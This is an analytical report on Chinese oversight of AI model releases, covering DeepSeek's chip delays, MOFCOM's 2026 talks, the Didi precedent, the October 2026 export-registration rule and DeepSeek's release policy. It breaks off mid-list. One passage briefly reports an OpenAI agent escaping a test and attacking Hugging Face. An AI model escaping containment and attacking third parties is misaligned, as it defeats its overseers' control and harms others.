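The Financial Times made the chip advice public on 14 August 2025. Regulators had encouraged DeepSeek to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend processors after R1 came out that January, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek then tried to train R1's planned successor, R2, on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team never completed a successful training run.

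DeepSeek compromised by using Nvidia chips for training and Huawei's for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Training is harder on the hardware because a very large number of chips have to work on one calculation for weeks, and a fault in a few of them can interrupt the rest, whereas inference splits into many small jobs. Trouble with Huawei's chips was the main reason R2 missed a launch planned for May, according to *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025), which relays the newspaper's three sources. The failed run that ChinaTalk connects with V4's delay may be the same one.

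R2 was probably little more than a plan when officials first gave this advice, so DeepSeek could not have told them anything firm about its abilities. They may have learned more once the work went wrong, because a company explaining why it can't follow official advice has to give some details, such as how large the training run was, what failed and when it still hopes to launch. Huawei's engineers probably saw much of this themselves. Huawei is central to the government's chip policy and could have told officials, although it had little reason to draw attention to a failure of its own product.

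Even a full account of these problems would have contained almost nothing about risk. Records of a failed training run show whether the chips work, but there is no finished model yet to test for dangers such as helping someone attack a power grid.

DeepSeek's response suggests that the advice was influential but not binding. The company lost months trying to follow it, then returned to Nvidia's chips for the part of the job that Huawei's could not do. Officials kept pressing the whole industry, and days before the Financial Times report, Beijing warned AI companies against buying Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with US export limits, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). But there is no public sign that officials punished DeepSeek, and in June 2026 a state fund bought some of its shares.

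Officials delayed a major model without any legal power over its release, and apparently without meaning to. This happened only because they influenced the choice of chips before training. Once a lab has a finished model, a chip shortage can slow its hosted service but won't stop the lab from uploading the weights.

### The Commerce Ministry's talks in summer 2026

The 2026 talks dealt more directly with releases. From about early June, MOFCOM led a series of meetings with technology companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on three people familiar with the discussions. Officials from the NDRC, the state planner, also attended. The main subject was whether to restrict overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

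Reuters attributed each option to a different number of sources:

- Two sources said participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and more open ones.
- One said officials talked about making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law.
- The same source said officials raised the possibility of new rules on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups.

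Two sources added that the limits might apply only to future models, but Reuters could not learn when or whether they would take effect. The Financial Times reported on 21 July that the talks also covered chips. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, summarised the report in a podcast that week. She said officials were considering limits on sending training data and model weights abroad, and had apparently discussed stopping foreign factories from making chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance.

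The US government had just imposed such a restriction on hosted models. In June it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. MOFCOM could get the same result from a Chinese company that doesn't release its weights, but with an open model it would have to act before the weights were released.

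Mythos was another reason for the talks. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried about its ability to exploit software flaws and feared Washington might use it against China. But most of Beijing's other measures that year were meant to keep technology and people in the country. In April the NDRC ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. In June the authorities tightened the rules on overseas deals, and they also extended travel curbs to leading AI staff at private firms.

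Keeping valuable technology in China is a different aim from keeping dangerous models off the internet. An efficient new training method might be worth protecting even if the model it produces is harmless, and a model could be good at writing malware without using any technique that foreign labs lack. An official looking for trade secrets would ask the company about its methods, but might never ask how people could misuse the model.

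It is unclear how much the companies disclosed about particular models. Officials can discuss a rule for "future models" without hearing about any of them. To set a threshold, they would need a rough idea of what was coming, but a company that feared the threshold would have reason to play down its next model or point out that American ones were stronger. It would also be careful about what it said in front of competitors.

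Suppose MOFCOM invites Heron, the invented lab, to such a meeting in June. An official asks Heron's head of government relations about the company's plans. She says a larger model should be ready in the autumn but will still trail the best American ones, which is what Heron's engineers believe at the time. In September, Heron 4 turns out to be much better than expected at finding software flaws. The ministry still has her answer from June, and the meeting did not oblige her to correct it.

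However, these talks are better than most other channels at getting information to officials who could act on it. If a company mentions a worrying model to MOFCOM, the ministry could write an export rule about it. Reuters did not list the CAC, which has the most experience testing models, among the attendees.

### What the companies probably objected to

Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu did not respond to Reuters, so their objections have to be inferred from what people in the industry said elsewhere. The closest thing to a public reply is an internal memo in which Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argued that advanced AI should remain broadly accessible, and that safety comes more from wide participation, sharing and oversight than from technological barriers. The evidence is thin because the memo is known through *Zhipu Founder Advocates for Open Frontier AI* (2026), a newsroom item from the digital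 wallet company Cobo. The item appeared six days after the Reuters story and suggested that the memo might put Tang at odds with the government's direction.

Tang's argument serves Zhipu's interests, since the company depends on developers adopting its open models, but a later incident partly supports it. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and attacked the hosting site Hugging Face. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on commercial American models blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. According to Schaefer, Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 instead. GLM-5.2's lack of such restrictions would also have helped an attacker, so the case supports Tang's point about access better than his point about safety.

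Money was probably the more pressing objection. After visiting Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) reported in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that text chatbots earn little in China and that labs increasingly depend on foreign customers for growth. A ban on foreign access would hurt the part of their business that is growing. Schaefer made a similar argument about the national interest. Companies around the world want cheap models they can control, and few American labs offer a competitive one, so a permanent ban would give up the strongest position Chinese software has ever had abroad.

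### Proposals for a tiered system

Some of the thinking behind the talks may have come from lawyers. In May 2026 the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI. One participant, Gu Lingyun of Peking University, worried that once people have modified published weights and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a system of three tiers, which the Jamestown Foundation describes:

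| Technology | Treatment under Chen's proposal |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | The developer files with a regulator |
| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment |
| Core technology bearing on national security | In principle no open release, or only a limited one under strict control |

The middle tier comes close to pre-release review, and would qualify if the developer had to pass the assessment before publishing. The proposal's weak point is sorting models into tiers. Whether a model belongs in the first or second tier depends on what it can do, which a regulator can't tell from its size or name, so somebody has to test it first. If the developer does the testing and chooses the tier, a lab that missed a dangerous ability would file the model as basic technology and publish it the same week.

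Huang Li, another scholar whose work Jamestown cites, suggested a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise parts of a chemical or biological weapon, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The second criterion could cover almost every strong coding model, since programmers routinely use such models to find flaws in their own code. A workable version would need to set a limit on how much help a model could give.

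Neither proposal was law. A court's roundtable can't bind MOFCOM, and Chen was giving an academic opinion. But the idea spread, and by late July Yuyuan Tantian, the commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, was explaining the logic of tiers to a general audience.

Schaefer guessed that officials would try to let labs offer a new model online at once but publish its weights only after a strict security assessment or with a licence. Moonshot chose a similar sequence for Kimi K3, leaving about ten days between the two steps. Under Schaefer's version, officials would decide how long the gap lasted, and they could use it to try the model and look for signs of abuse while the company could still shut it down.

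She also thought MOFCOM would run such a scheme badly. Its rare earth export licences had faced long delays even when the buyer, the seller and China's leaders all wanted the deal. MOFCOM also has no expertise in AI safety, so it would depend on other people's tests. Schaefer compared this to the CAC's controls on exporting data, where companies faced a backlog for two and a half years. The rules allowed only safe transfers but did not define "safe", and no official wanted to be blamed for approving an unsafe one.

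Judging by this comparison, it may be hard to make a review both quick and serious. An official who can't justify approving a model but is afraid to reject it may delay the decision until the model is out of date.

### Lab leaders who reported no pressure

Leaders of Chinese labs gave a different account at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which opened on 17 July, ten days after the Reuters story. They told Alvin Wang Graylin, one of three contributors the Asia Society sent there, that the government was not pressing them to close their weights. They described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as a business matter.

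Graylin saw three ways to reconcile these statements with the press reports. The labs might not know about the plans, officials might disagree among themselves, or the restrictions might be narrower than a general move to closed weights.

The first explanation can't apply to Alibaba, ByteDance or Zhipu as companies, since Reuters reported that they attended the meetings. It could apply to companies Reuters did not name, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, because Graylin does not say which leaders spoke to him. It could even apply to individuals at a company that took part, if the company sent lobbyists to the ministry and its chief scientist to the conference. But anyone who followed the news would have heard of the talks by then, so "not knowing" can only mean that officials had not consulted them.

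Officials could plausibly disagree, too. MOFCOM and the NDRC have different jobs, and an official could cite Xi's speech at the conference in support of either openness or control. Xi put open source first, then asked for AI to remain "safe and controllable".

The best explanation is that officials were discussing narrower restrictions, which resolves much of the conflict between the accounts. The meetings were about access from abroad, possibly only to future models, and officials had not decided anything. A lab leader who knew this could still truthfully say that nobody had told the company to close its weights. Alibaba's behaviour supports this explanation. Earlier in 2026 it had offered the most powerful version of Qwen3.6 only through its own programming interface, but in July, around the time of the talks, it promised to publish the weights of its largest Qwen3.8 model. It would probably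 not have made that promise if it had just received a strong hint to close its models.

Another possible explanation is that the leaders were being careful. They were speaking to visitors from an American organisation, at a conference where Xi had just praised open source, in a year when the authorities were restricting travel by AI staff. It would have been unwise to say that the ministry was pressuring them. Their statements are therefore better evidence that no order existed than that no official had expressed a preference.

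Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. By his account, regulators paid little attention to chemical and biological misuse, and the labs mostly treated safety as complying with government rules. If neither side considers a model's dangerous abilities its responsibility, officials and labs may not discuss them even when they meet.

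### Whether Beijing chose not to intervene

Webster infers from the lack of a block that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

The claim that officials don't see these models as an unacceptable risk is nearly impossible to dispute if taken literally, because it holds even for an official who has never heard of them. Many readers will take it as the stronger claim that officials looked at the models and judged the risk acceptable. That would require officials to have known about each model in time, understood what it could do, and had some way of acting.

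Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in five is so capable that officials would want to block it if they examined it properly. If they find and stop nine out of ten of those, a model that is released has about a 2 percent chance of being one they would have blocked. If they stop only three out of ten, the chance is about 15 percent. Official silence about a release is therefore much stronger evidence of approval under a good system of advance notice than under a poor one.

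The three models differ a good deal in this respect.

Kimi K3 fits Webster's argument best. Moonshot opened it to the public in mid-July, and within days Lawfare was discussing the release of its weights, promised for 27 July. Members of the US administration were talking about sanctions, and MOFCOM had already spent weeks considering limits on this kind of model. Officials must have known about the model, and they had time to call Moonshot. But they may have had no procedure for stopping the release. Someone would have had to take responsibility for blocking China's most admired new model under a rule that did not yet exist, days after Xi called for more open source.

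DeepSeek V4 came out in April, before the reported talks began. Officials had been urging DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, and the press had reported the planned release month two weeks earlier, so officials surely expected the model. It is less clear whether they knew how good it was. DeepSeek wrote in its technical paper that V4 trailed the best models by about three to six months, as CFR pointed out. An official who received an honest summary in advance would probably not have been alarmed.

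**GLM-5.2** is the hardest to judge because there is little public evidence of what officials knew before its release. It was out by early July, and Zhipu was in talks with MOFCOM around that time. Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese language model to rank among the world's top three on leading benchmarks. Its quality may have surprised the government, as R1's apparently did.

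Webster has good reasons to think that well-informed officials would have let all three go ahead. A joint analysis by the US and British governments found that the best Chinese models were well behind the top American ones at cyberattacks, although Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. The open releases also brought China prestige, foreign users and investment. An engineer at Zhipu told the Jamestown Foundation that few people have enough computing power to threaten China with such a model, and that the United States, which does, already has better ones. That argument is more reassuring about an attack by Washington than about criminals, who can rent computing power.

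Webster also suggests that officials can learn what is coming by watching American labs, without contacting Chinese ones. If the best open Chinese models are about six months behind, a frightening new ability should appear in the United States first, and Beijing would have time to block the Chinese release. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so an official who trusted the six-month estimate would have expected a Chinese counterpart by about October.

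However, the estimate can't replace advance notice. It gives roughly the season in which a type of ability will appear, but an official who wants to stop a release needs the company's name and a date. The gap is also an average across many tasks, so a Chinese lab could catch up sooner in one of them. Hacking would be a natural candidate, because labs compete hard to make their models good at programming.

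Officials' actions after the releases are better evidence for Webster's view than their silence beforehand. If they had discovered too late that Kimi K3 was unacceptable, they would probably have punished Moonshot publicly. There is no public sign that they did, and the company published another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that autumn. This evidence holds whether or not anyone in government knew about K3 in time. But it covers only risks that have become visible, because officials would not have punished Moonshot for a flaw that nobody had yet found or exploited.

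Webster thinks leaders could drop this tolerance if someone used a Chinese model in a serious cyberattack or showed that one could help create a new pathogen. Mark Witzke, a specialist in US-China technology policy, told Shen that China might come to consider such models too dangerous to release, especially in open form. Webster adds that instead of banning releases, officials could require labs to remove hazardous material from the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests. Someone would still have to examine the model before its release to check whether the lab had done so.

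### The warning to Didi in 2021

The ride-hailing company Didi is a precedent for a Chinese company acting against official advice. In the weeks before its New York listing in June 2021, the CAC suggested that Didi postpone it and examine the security of its network, The Wall Street Journal reported at the time. The agency was concerned about the data Didi held on Chinese passengers and roads, but it did not order a delay. Didi's investors wanted the listing, and the company went ahead on 30 June, raising about $4.4 billion.

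The CAC announced an investigation two days later. On 4 July it told app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi said it had not known before the listing that the regulator would take these steps. That may be true even if the reports of a warning are right, because a regulator can suggest that a company wait without saying what will happen if it doesn't. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and a month later the CAC fined it 8.026 billion yuan for breaking data laws.

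Ten days after Didi's listing, the CAC also published draft changes to its Cybersecurity Review Measures to close the loophole Didi had used. Since February 2022, an internet platform with personal information on more than one million users has had to apply for a review before it lists in a foreign country. If the reviewers find a threat to national security, the company is not allowed to list.

Advance notice of an AI model's release is not enough if the recipient can only make suggestions. The CAC knew about Didi's plans, had concerns and reportedly told the company about them, but the listing still went ahead. An official who learned of a risky model two days before its release could likewise advise against it and see it released anyway. The Didi case also shows that Beijing can replace failed advice with a binding review within months once it decides that it needs one.

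Founders have also had five years to learn from Didi's punishment, and most AI companies today would probably heed the kind of hint that Didi ignored in 2021. Informal advice is therefore more powerful now than the Didi case suggests, provided the official knows enough to give it.

The differences are mostly about timing and the chance to correct a mistake:

| | Didi's listing in 2021 | An open-weight release |
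|---|---|---|
| Public warning | A prospectus about three weeks before trading | An announced date in some cases, nothing in others |
| Who else has to take part | Banks, an exchange and the US securities regulator | A hosting site where anyone can open an account |
| What officials can do afterwards | Remove the app, fine the company, press it to delist | Punish the company, but not recall the copies |
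| What could trigger a compulsory review | The number of users whose data it holds | What the model can do, which somebody has to test |

The last row would cause regulators the most trouble. Didi had hundreds of millions of users, so it was clearly over the threshold. A model's danger can't be counted so simply. Regulators could use the computing power used to train the model, which is easier to measure than its abilities, but a smaller model can still be dangerous if it is good at a harmful task.

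The timetable would also be hard to apply to model releases. Under the revised measures, reviewers have 10 working days to decide whether a case needs a review and 30 to carry out an ordinary one, and other agencies have 15 to respond. The total is 11 weeks, and a difficult case can take several months more. A company can accept that wait for a one-time share listing, but the same procedure could have delayed the release of Kimi K3's weights until K3.1 Pro was almost ready.

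Beijing moved faster after the summer talks than it had after Didi. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the registration requirement for listed technology exports took effect on 16 October 2026, less than three months after Kimi K3's weights came out, and officials proposed controls on 23 AI technologies the same day. Unlike in Didi's case, as far as is publicly known, no company had first ignored a request to wait.

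## Registration before export: Announcement No. 48 of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they want to prohibit or restrict. The ministries invited comments on the list, and ordered companies to register exports of those technologies in advance, with immediate effect. Companies must therefore tell MOFCOM about certain releases beforehand, which no rule required during its summer talks with the labs. Only the duty to register is in force; the proposed prohibitions and restrictions are not.

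### The draft list

China's export catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and restricted ones, which a company may export with a licence. The last revision, in July 2025, added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The October draft would add 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine.

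The AI entries extend well beyond language models to include voiceprint recognition and the design of stacked AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AI agents above a certain performance level would be restricted, and agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work would be prohibited.

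Comments closed on 15 November. There is no public sign that the ministries had adopted or changed the list by early December, and quick adoption would have been unusual. In the last broad revision, MOFCOM's December 2022 notice set a comment deadline of 28 January 2023, and the final catalogue appeared almost eleven months later. The ministries kept four of the seven new entries they had proposed, and narrowed or clarified some of the new ones after hearing from industry, according to the law firm Han Kun. The smaller battery revision took about six months, from January to July 2025.

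The AI entries could move faster, because much of the bargaining happened before publication. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by the state-linked commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, reports that officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng who joined the discussions told the account that officials kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry developed. Even so, the registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, so this temporary measure could run well into 2027.

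### Which models the draft covers

For large models, the draft has three numerical tests, and a model that meets any one of them is restricted:

- its training took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations
- it has more than 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities put it in the global top ten

A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Labs rarely publish an exact count, but there is a standard estimate:

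training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how the parameter should change. Only active parameters are counted because many of the largest models are divided into sub-networks and use only a few of them for any one token. The parameters in the idle sub-networks add to the model's size but add little to the computation needed to train it.

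Suppose that Heron 4, the invented lab's new model, has 2.2 trillion parameters in total, of which 60 billion are active, and that Heron trained it on 40 trillion tokens. The estimate is then:

6 × (60 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) = 1.44 × 10²⁵

This is about a seventh of the limit. With the same training data, Heron 4 would need more than 400 billion active parameters to reach 10²⁶. The model is restricted anyway, because its 2.2 trillion total parameters exceed the size limit.

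Chinese labs are short of chips, so the size limit will probably restrict more of their models than the compute limit will. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters, which comes to about a thirtieth of the compute limit. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters in total, according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese export-control consultancy. Eastmoney's *从1.6万亿到5万亿*, a post on a Chinese finance site, gives 2.4 trillion for Qwen3.8 Max and 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. A new model the size of K3 or Qwen3.8 Max would be restricted on size alone, but one the size of V4 Pro would not.

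The top-ten test is the only one of the three based on what a model can do, and it will be the hardest to apply. Neither Yuyuan Tantian's post nor English-language coverage of it names a ranking. Published rankings disagree, and a model's place depends on whether one counts every version that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell. The lab also has to decide before release, when no outside ranking includes its model yet. It can run the usual benchmarks itself and compare results, but if the model ranks ninth on one and fourteenth on another, whether it meets the test is open to dispute.

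A fairly small model trained to attack computer networks could fall below all three limits, but the draft covers hacking in separate entries. It would prohibit technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. MOFCOM's spokesperson said such technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure and would endanger everyone's security if non-state groups obtained it.

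These entries come closer than the CAC's content tests to covering the dangers people worry about with open weights. But they describe technologies, and as with Huang Li's proposed list of models that nobody may publish, it is unclear which general-purpose models would count. Officials could read the prohibited entry so broadly that labs could not publish their best models, or so narrowly that it covers only purpose-built attack tools, which a lab like DeepSeek does not make.

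#### Models trained on sensitive data

Other rules depend on training data and apply to models of any size. The draft would prohibit the export of models trained on "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". Both terms come from the Data Security Law of 2021. Core data is data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is a wider class, which ministries and local governments catalogue for their own sectors and regions.

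A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore be restricted if its developer trained it on hospital records that the health authorities class as important. The concern seems to be that someone abroad could extract the records from the weights, or benefit from data that China wants to keep, and has little to do with how people might misuse the model. It is difficult to determine from a finished model what data it was trained on, so MOFCOM would mostly have to rely on the developer's account.

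### What a company has to register

A company must register before it does any of the following with a listed technology:

1. It transfers ownership to someone abroad, for example by selling a patent.
2. It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. The technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity.
4. It makes any other kind of export for which MOFCOM has expressly required registration.

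The announcement also covers exports that had begun by 16 October but were not complete. The item about foreign control would cover deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, which the state planner had to unwind. An open-weight release fits best under licensing. When DeepSeek publishes weights under the MIT License, it gives everyone permission to use them, including people outside China.

MOFCOM lists the main things that an exporter enters in its online system. They suit an ordinary sale much better than a download:

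| Entry | Heron licenses Heron 4 to a bank in Singapore | Heron publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The parties | Heron and the bank | Heron and anyone at all |
| Destination | Singapore | Everywhere |
| Technology | Heron 4 | Heron 4 |
| Use | Detecting fraud | Whatever people choose |
| Expected value | The price in the contract | Nothing |

A company sending several technologies to the same recipient at once may combine them in one entry, but otherwise it should in principle make separate entries. Taken literally, this would require one entry per downloader, which is impossible for a popular model, so officials must accept something simpler in practice. Perhaps the company names the hosting site as the recipient, or just writes that the release is public. If it named Hugging Face, an American company, the entry would be formally correct, but the ministry would learn almost nothing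 about who will use the model.

The main entries do not require Heron to supply safety evidence, such as test results, a risk assessment or an account through which officials could try the model. MOFCOM says the list covers only the main contents and leaves the details to the form, so the form may include further questions, but nothing in the announcement suggests a safety test. The entry on use comes closest to providing a place for a warning. A lab could write there that its model might help someone attack a hospital, although there would be better places to raise that concern.

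The main entries do not include a release date either. Registration has to come before the export, but the ministries set no minimum interval between the two. Heron could register at nine on Thursday morning and publish the weights at noon. MOFCOM's advantage over the labs' party branches and shareholders is that the company has a legal duty to tell it about a model that is in scope, even if nobody there wants to.

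### The easier route for open source

MOFCOM plans to exempt technology from the controls if it is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A company that wants to publish a restricted AI technology for the first time would get an automatic licence. The ministry says this arrangement will basically achieve 即报即出, roughly "out as soon as reported".

The automatic licence is planned for after the list is adopted. Until then, a company does not need any licence under the draft entries and only has to register.

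The exemption for public technology is practical, since controlling the export of something anyone can download would be pointless. Kimi K3's weights came out in July, so they should be exempt even though the model is well over 2 trillion parameters. If a lab published a restricted model without registering it, it would have broken the rule, but other companies could then argue that they were free to export copies because the model was public. It is unclear how far the exemption extends to modified models. If a startup retrains K3 on its own data, the resulting model is partly public and partly new.

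According to MOFCOM's spokesperson, the basic test is whether a restricted technology leaves China. Hosted access is therefore not controlled, and MOFCOM also excludes lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. But installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export. If the servers belong to the Chinese company's own overseas cloud, where MOFCOM considers the risk relatively controllable, the company can use the automatic licence.

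Heron needs an ordinary licence to install Heron 4 on the Singapore bank's own servers, because the technology leaves China and Heron does not control the machines. If Heron instead publishes the weights worldwide, it gets an automatic licence, and the bank can download the model the same day. This result is strange, because publishing makes the model available to everyone rather than to one known customer with a contract, and no one can recall the files.

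This is backwards as a way to prevent misuse. It makes more sense if the ministries are mainly worried about a foreign rival buying valuable know-how in a private deal. An open release gives no single buyer an advantage, and it brings Chinese companies users and prestige. MOFCOM says its reason is to support an open-source ecosystem, which agrees with what Xi said in Shanghai in July. It has also promised extra help with exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for joint projects, so diplomacy plays a part.

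### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

Late on Thursday, 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration. The rule had taken effect six days earlier, and only four of those days were working days.

English-language reports claimed more than the Chinese text supports. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that the companies had gone through the registration procedure and had "completed" open-sourcing and licensing for use abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quoted a translation in which they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". AsiaOne carried a story that they had won state approval for global use of their models. The Chinese sentence does not mention approval, and it would also be true if the two companies had only filled in an online form and then carried on as before.

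The post does not name the models either. They may have been new models or ones the companies were already exporting on 16 October, which they would also have had to register. Neither company immediately answered reporters' questions. Zhipu was not mentioned, though the weights of its GLM-5.3 were public by late October. Zhipu may have published them before the registration requirement began, judged that the requirement did not cover the model, or registered a few days later.

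Whichever models they were, four working days would not be enough for officials to receive a large model, retrain it to remove its safeguards and test what it could then do. By comparison, a new chatbot's CAC filing takes months. Officials could have tested the model earlier, during the consultations on the draft, but nobody has reported that they did.

The announcement was also useful publicity. Foreign developers had begun to worry that China would cut off its open models, and the announcement showed that two of the best-known labs had completed the new procedure in under a week. The next day Yuyuan Tantian added that internet users abroad were urging other Chinese labs to do the same. Beijing had good reason to make the first registrations quick and to publicize them, so later ones, for models that officials like less, could go differently.

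### Judging scope, licences and penalties

The company decides whether it has to register. MOFCOM's spokesperson said exporters should judge for themselves whether a technology falls within the temporary rule, and could consult the two ministries if they had difficulty. The numerical limits make this easy in some cases, since any lab knows how many parameters its model has. Global rank, "important data" and vulnerability discovery are harder to judge. According to Yuyuan Tantian, companies now care more about whether clearer operating guidance will follow.

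A lab that concludes its model is out of scope has nothing to submit, so the ministry may never learn that the question came up. Labs currently have little reason to cheat, because registering takes about an hour and does not seem to delay anything. If MOFCOM began to hold up releases, they would have more reason to cheat, and self-assessment would become less reliable. A lab might cut a model from 2.1 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion to avoid registering, and a lab near the top of the rankings might rely on one that placed it eleventh.

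Provincial governments have so far largely handled licences for restricted technologies. Under rules from 2009, a company applies to its province's commerce department, which examines the trade side of the deal while the provincial science department examines the technology. The two departments have 30 working days to decide. If they agree, the company may sign its contract and then apply for the licence itself, which can take another 15 working days, bringing the total to as much as nine weeks. An automatic licence would let open releases skip most of this procedure.

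If the AI entries follow the same route, officials in Hangzhou would handle DeepSeek's applications, and the provincial government there has little interest in delaying its best-known lab. But MOFCOM may prefer to keep the AI entries in Beijing, and the registration system is already centralized.

The ministries set out no penalty for failing to register. China's general regulations on technology trade punish the export of a prohibited technology, or of a restricted one without a licence. Serious cases can lead to prosecution for crimes such as smuggling or leaking state secrets. In lesser cases, MOFCOM can confiscate the illegal earnings and impose a fine of one to five times that amount. But these provisions will apply to the new AI entries only once they are in the catalogue, and a fine based on earnings is poorly suited to technology that a lab gives away.

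Nobody inspects a model when a lab uploads it, whereas customs officers can hold a crate of solar equipment until the exporter produces a licence, which the draft requires for solar production lines. Enforcing registration would therefore depend on labs fearing what officials might do afterwards. That fear is probably enough to make DeepSeek register, because it has a stock market listing to prepare.

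### Advance notice, or a gate that stands open

The October rule can be read as requiring notice without restricting releases. MOFCOM says the rule's purposes are to learn about export demand, manage exports more scientifically and guard against potential risks. The ministry's spokesperson promised that the great majority of AI technology would remain free to export once the list was in force. Yuyuan Tantian pointed out that MOFCOM had explained in more detail what it would not control than what it would.

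The rule is also close to the mildest option officials considered. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the options discussed in the summer ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The term "automatic licence" is reassuring too, because under China's Foreign Trade Law the ministry uses such licences to monitor trade in some freely traded goods and must grant them to anyone who applies properly.

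The other reading is that Beijing is still letting open models out but making clear that it could stop them, as a columnist argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). There is a good legal case for this. Once a technology is on the restricted list, exporting it without a licence is an offence, so the automatic licence is a concession that the ministry can narrow. It might exclude agents, or models above a certain size, without needing a new law. The duty to grant automatic licences also applies to freely traded goods, and may not extend to restricted technology.

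Some details outside the text support the same conclusion. MOFCOM's Bureau of Security and Control ran this consultation, which proposes to lengthen the catalogue, while its department for trade in services ran the 2022 consultation, which proposed to shorten it. Although Yuyuan Tantian's post offers reassurance, it describes the long-term aim as being able to carry out "targeted interception" of technology transfers that threaten national security.

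Registration and licensing give MOFCOM quite different powers, as the five questions bring out:

| | Registration, since 16 October 2026 | Automatic licence, if the ministries adopt the draft |
|---|---|---|
| When does the information arrive? | Before the weights go up, perhaps by an hour | Before the weights go up |
| What does it contain? | Mainly parties, destination, technology, use and value | Not yet settled in public |
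| Must the firm give it? | Yes, if it judges the model to be in scope | Yes, if it judges the model to be in scope |
| Who receives it? | MOFCOM | MOFCOM or a provincial commerce department |
| Can that recipient stop the release? | Not by refusing the registration | On paper, by refusing the licence or ending the automatic route |

Since October, registration is better read as notice. MOFCOM has no published procedure for refusing a registration, but the Foreign Trade Law lets it temporarily restrict or ban a particular technology outside the catalogue if the State Council approves. An official alarmed by an entry could try to use this emergency power, but would have to persuade the State Council before the lab published, based on a form that might contain only the model's name and the words "public release".

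If the ministries adopt the draft roughly as it stands, the gate reading becomes the more accurate description of the law, though perhaps not of daily practice. Blocking exports would lead foreign developers to treat every Chinese model as possibly the last, and the labs would lose customers they badly need. Beijing would probably block only a particular model or kind of model.

MOFCOM would then need some way to pick the right model. Officials could use size, compute and rank to identify powerful models, but not dangerous ones. Yuyuan Tantian's post argues that testing a model for safety costs far less than training one, so research institutes and government departments could do it themselves. If MOFCOM made the licence depend on such tests, it would have a real pre-release review. Neither the October announcement nor the spokesperson's remarks about automatic licences set that condition.

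The ministries have used the catalogue to control an export before. In August 2020, while ByteDance was negotiating the sale of TikTok's American business under pressure from the Trump administration, the two ministries added technology for personalised recommendations to the restricted list. ByteDance then needed a licence to sell the algorithm that made the app valuable, and it said it would comply. This worked because selling a company takes months, so the ministries could change the list during the talks. For an open release, they would need the catalogue entry, the licence requirement and an official prepared to refuse a licence to be in place before the lab uploads its files.

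## DeepSeek's own release approvals

An official who reads DeepSeek's export registration may learn little more than that a model is about to leave China, but the company's own staff should know much more by then. Under a policy DeepSeek published in summary on 3 December 2026, staff must test each new model for dangerous abilities, compare it with rival models, and decide separately whether to host it and whether to publish its weights.

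DeepSeek was testing for such dangers before it had a public policy. In 2025, according to Digitimes, unnamed sources told the South China Morning Post that the company had quietly finished evaluating its models for the most serious risks. Outsiders did not learn the scope or timing of the evaluation.

### Four risks and three tiers

DeepSeek's policy covers four areas of risk:

- **Cyberattack**, where a model makes it easier to break into computer systems.
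- **Chemical and biological harm**, such as help with designing a weapon.
- **Harmful manipulation**, meaning persuasion or deception on a large scale.
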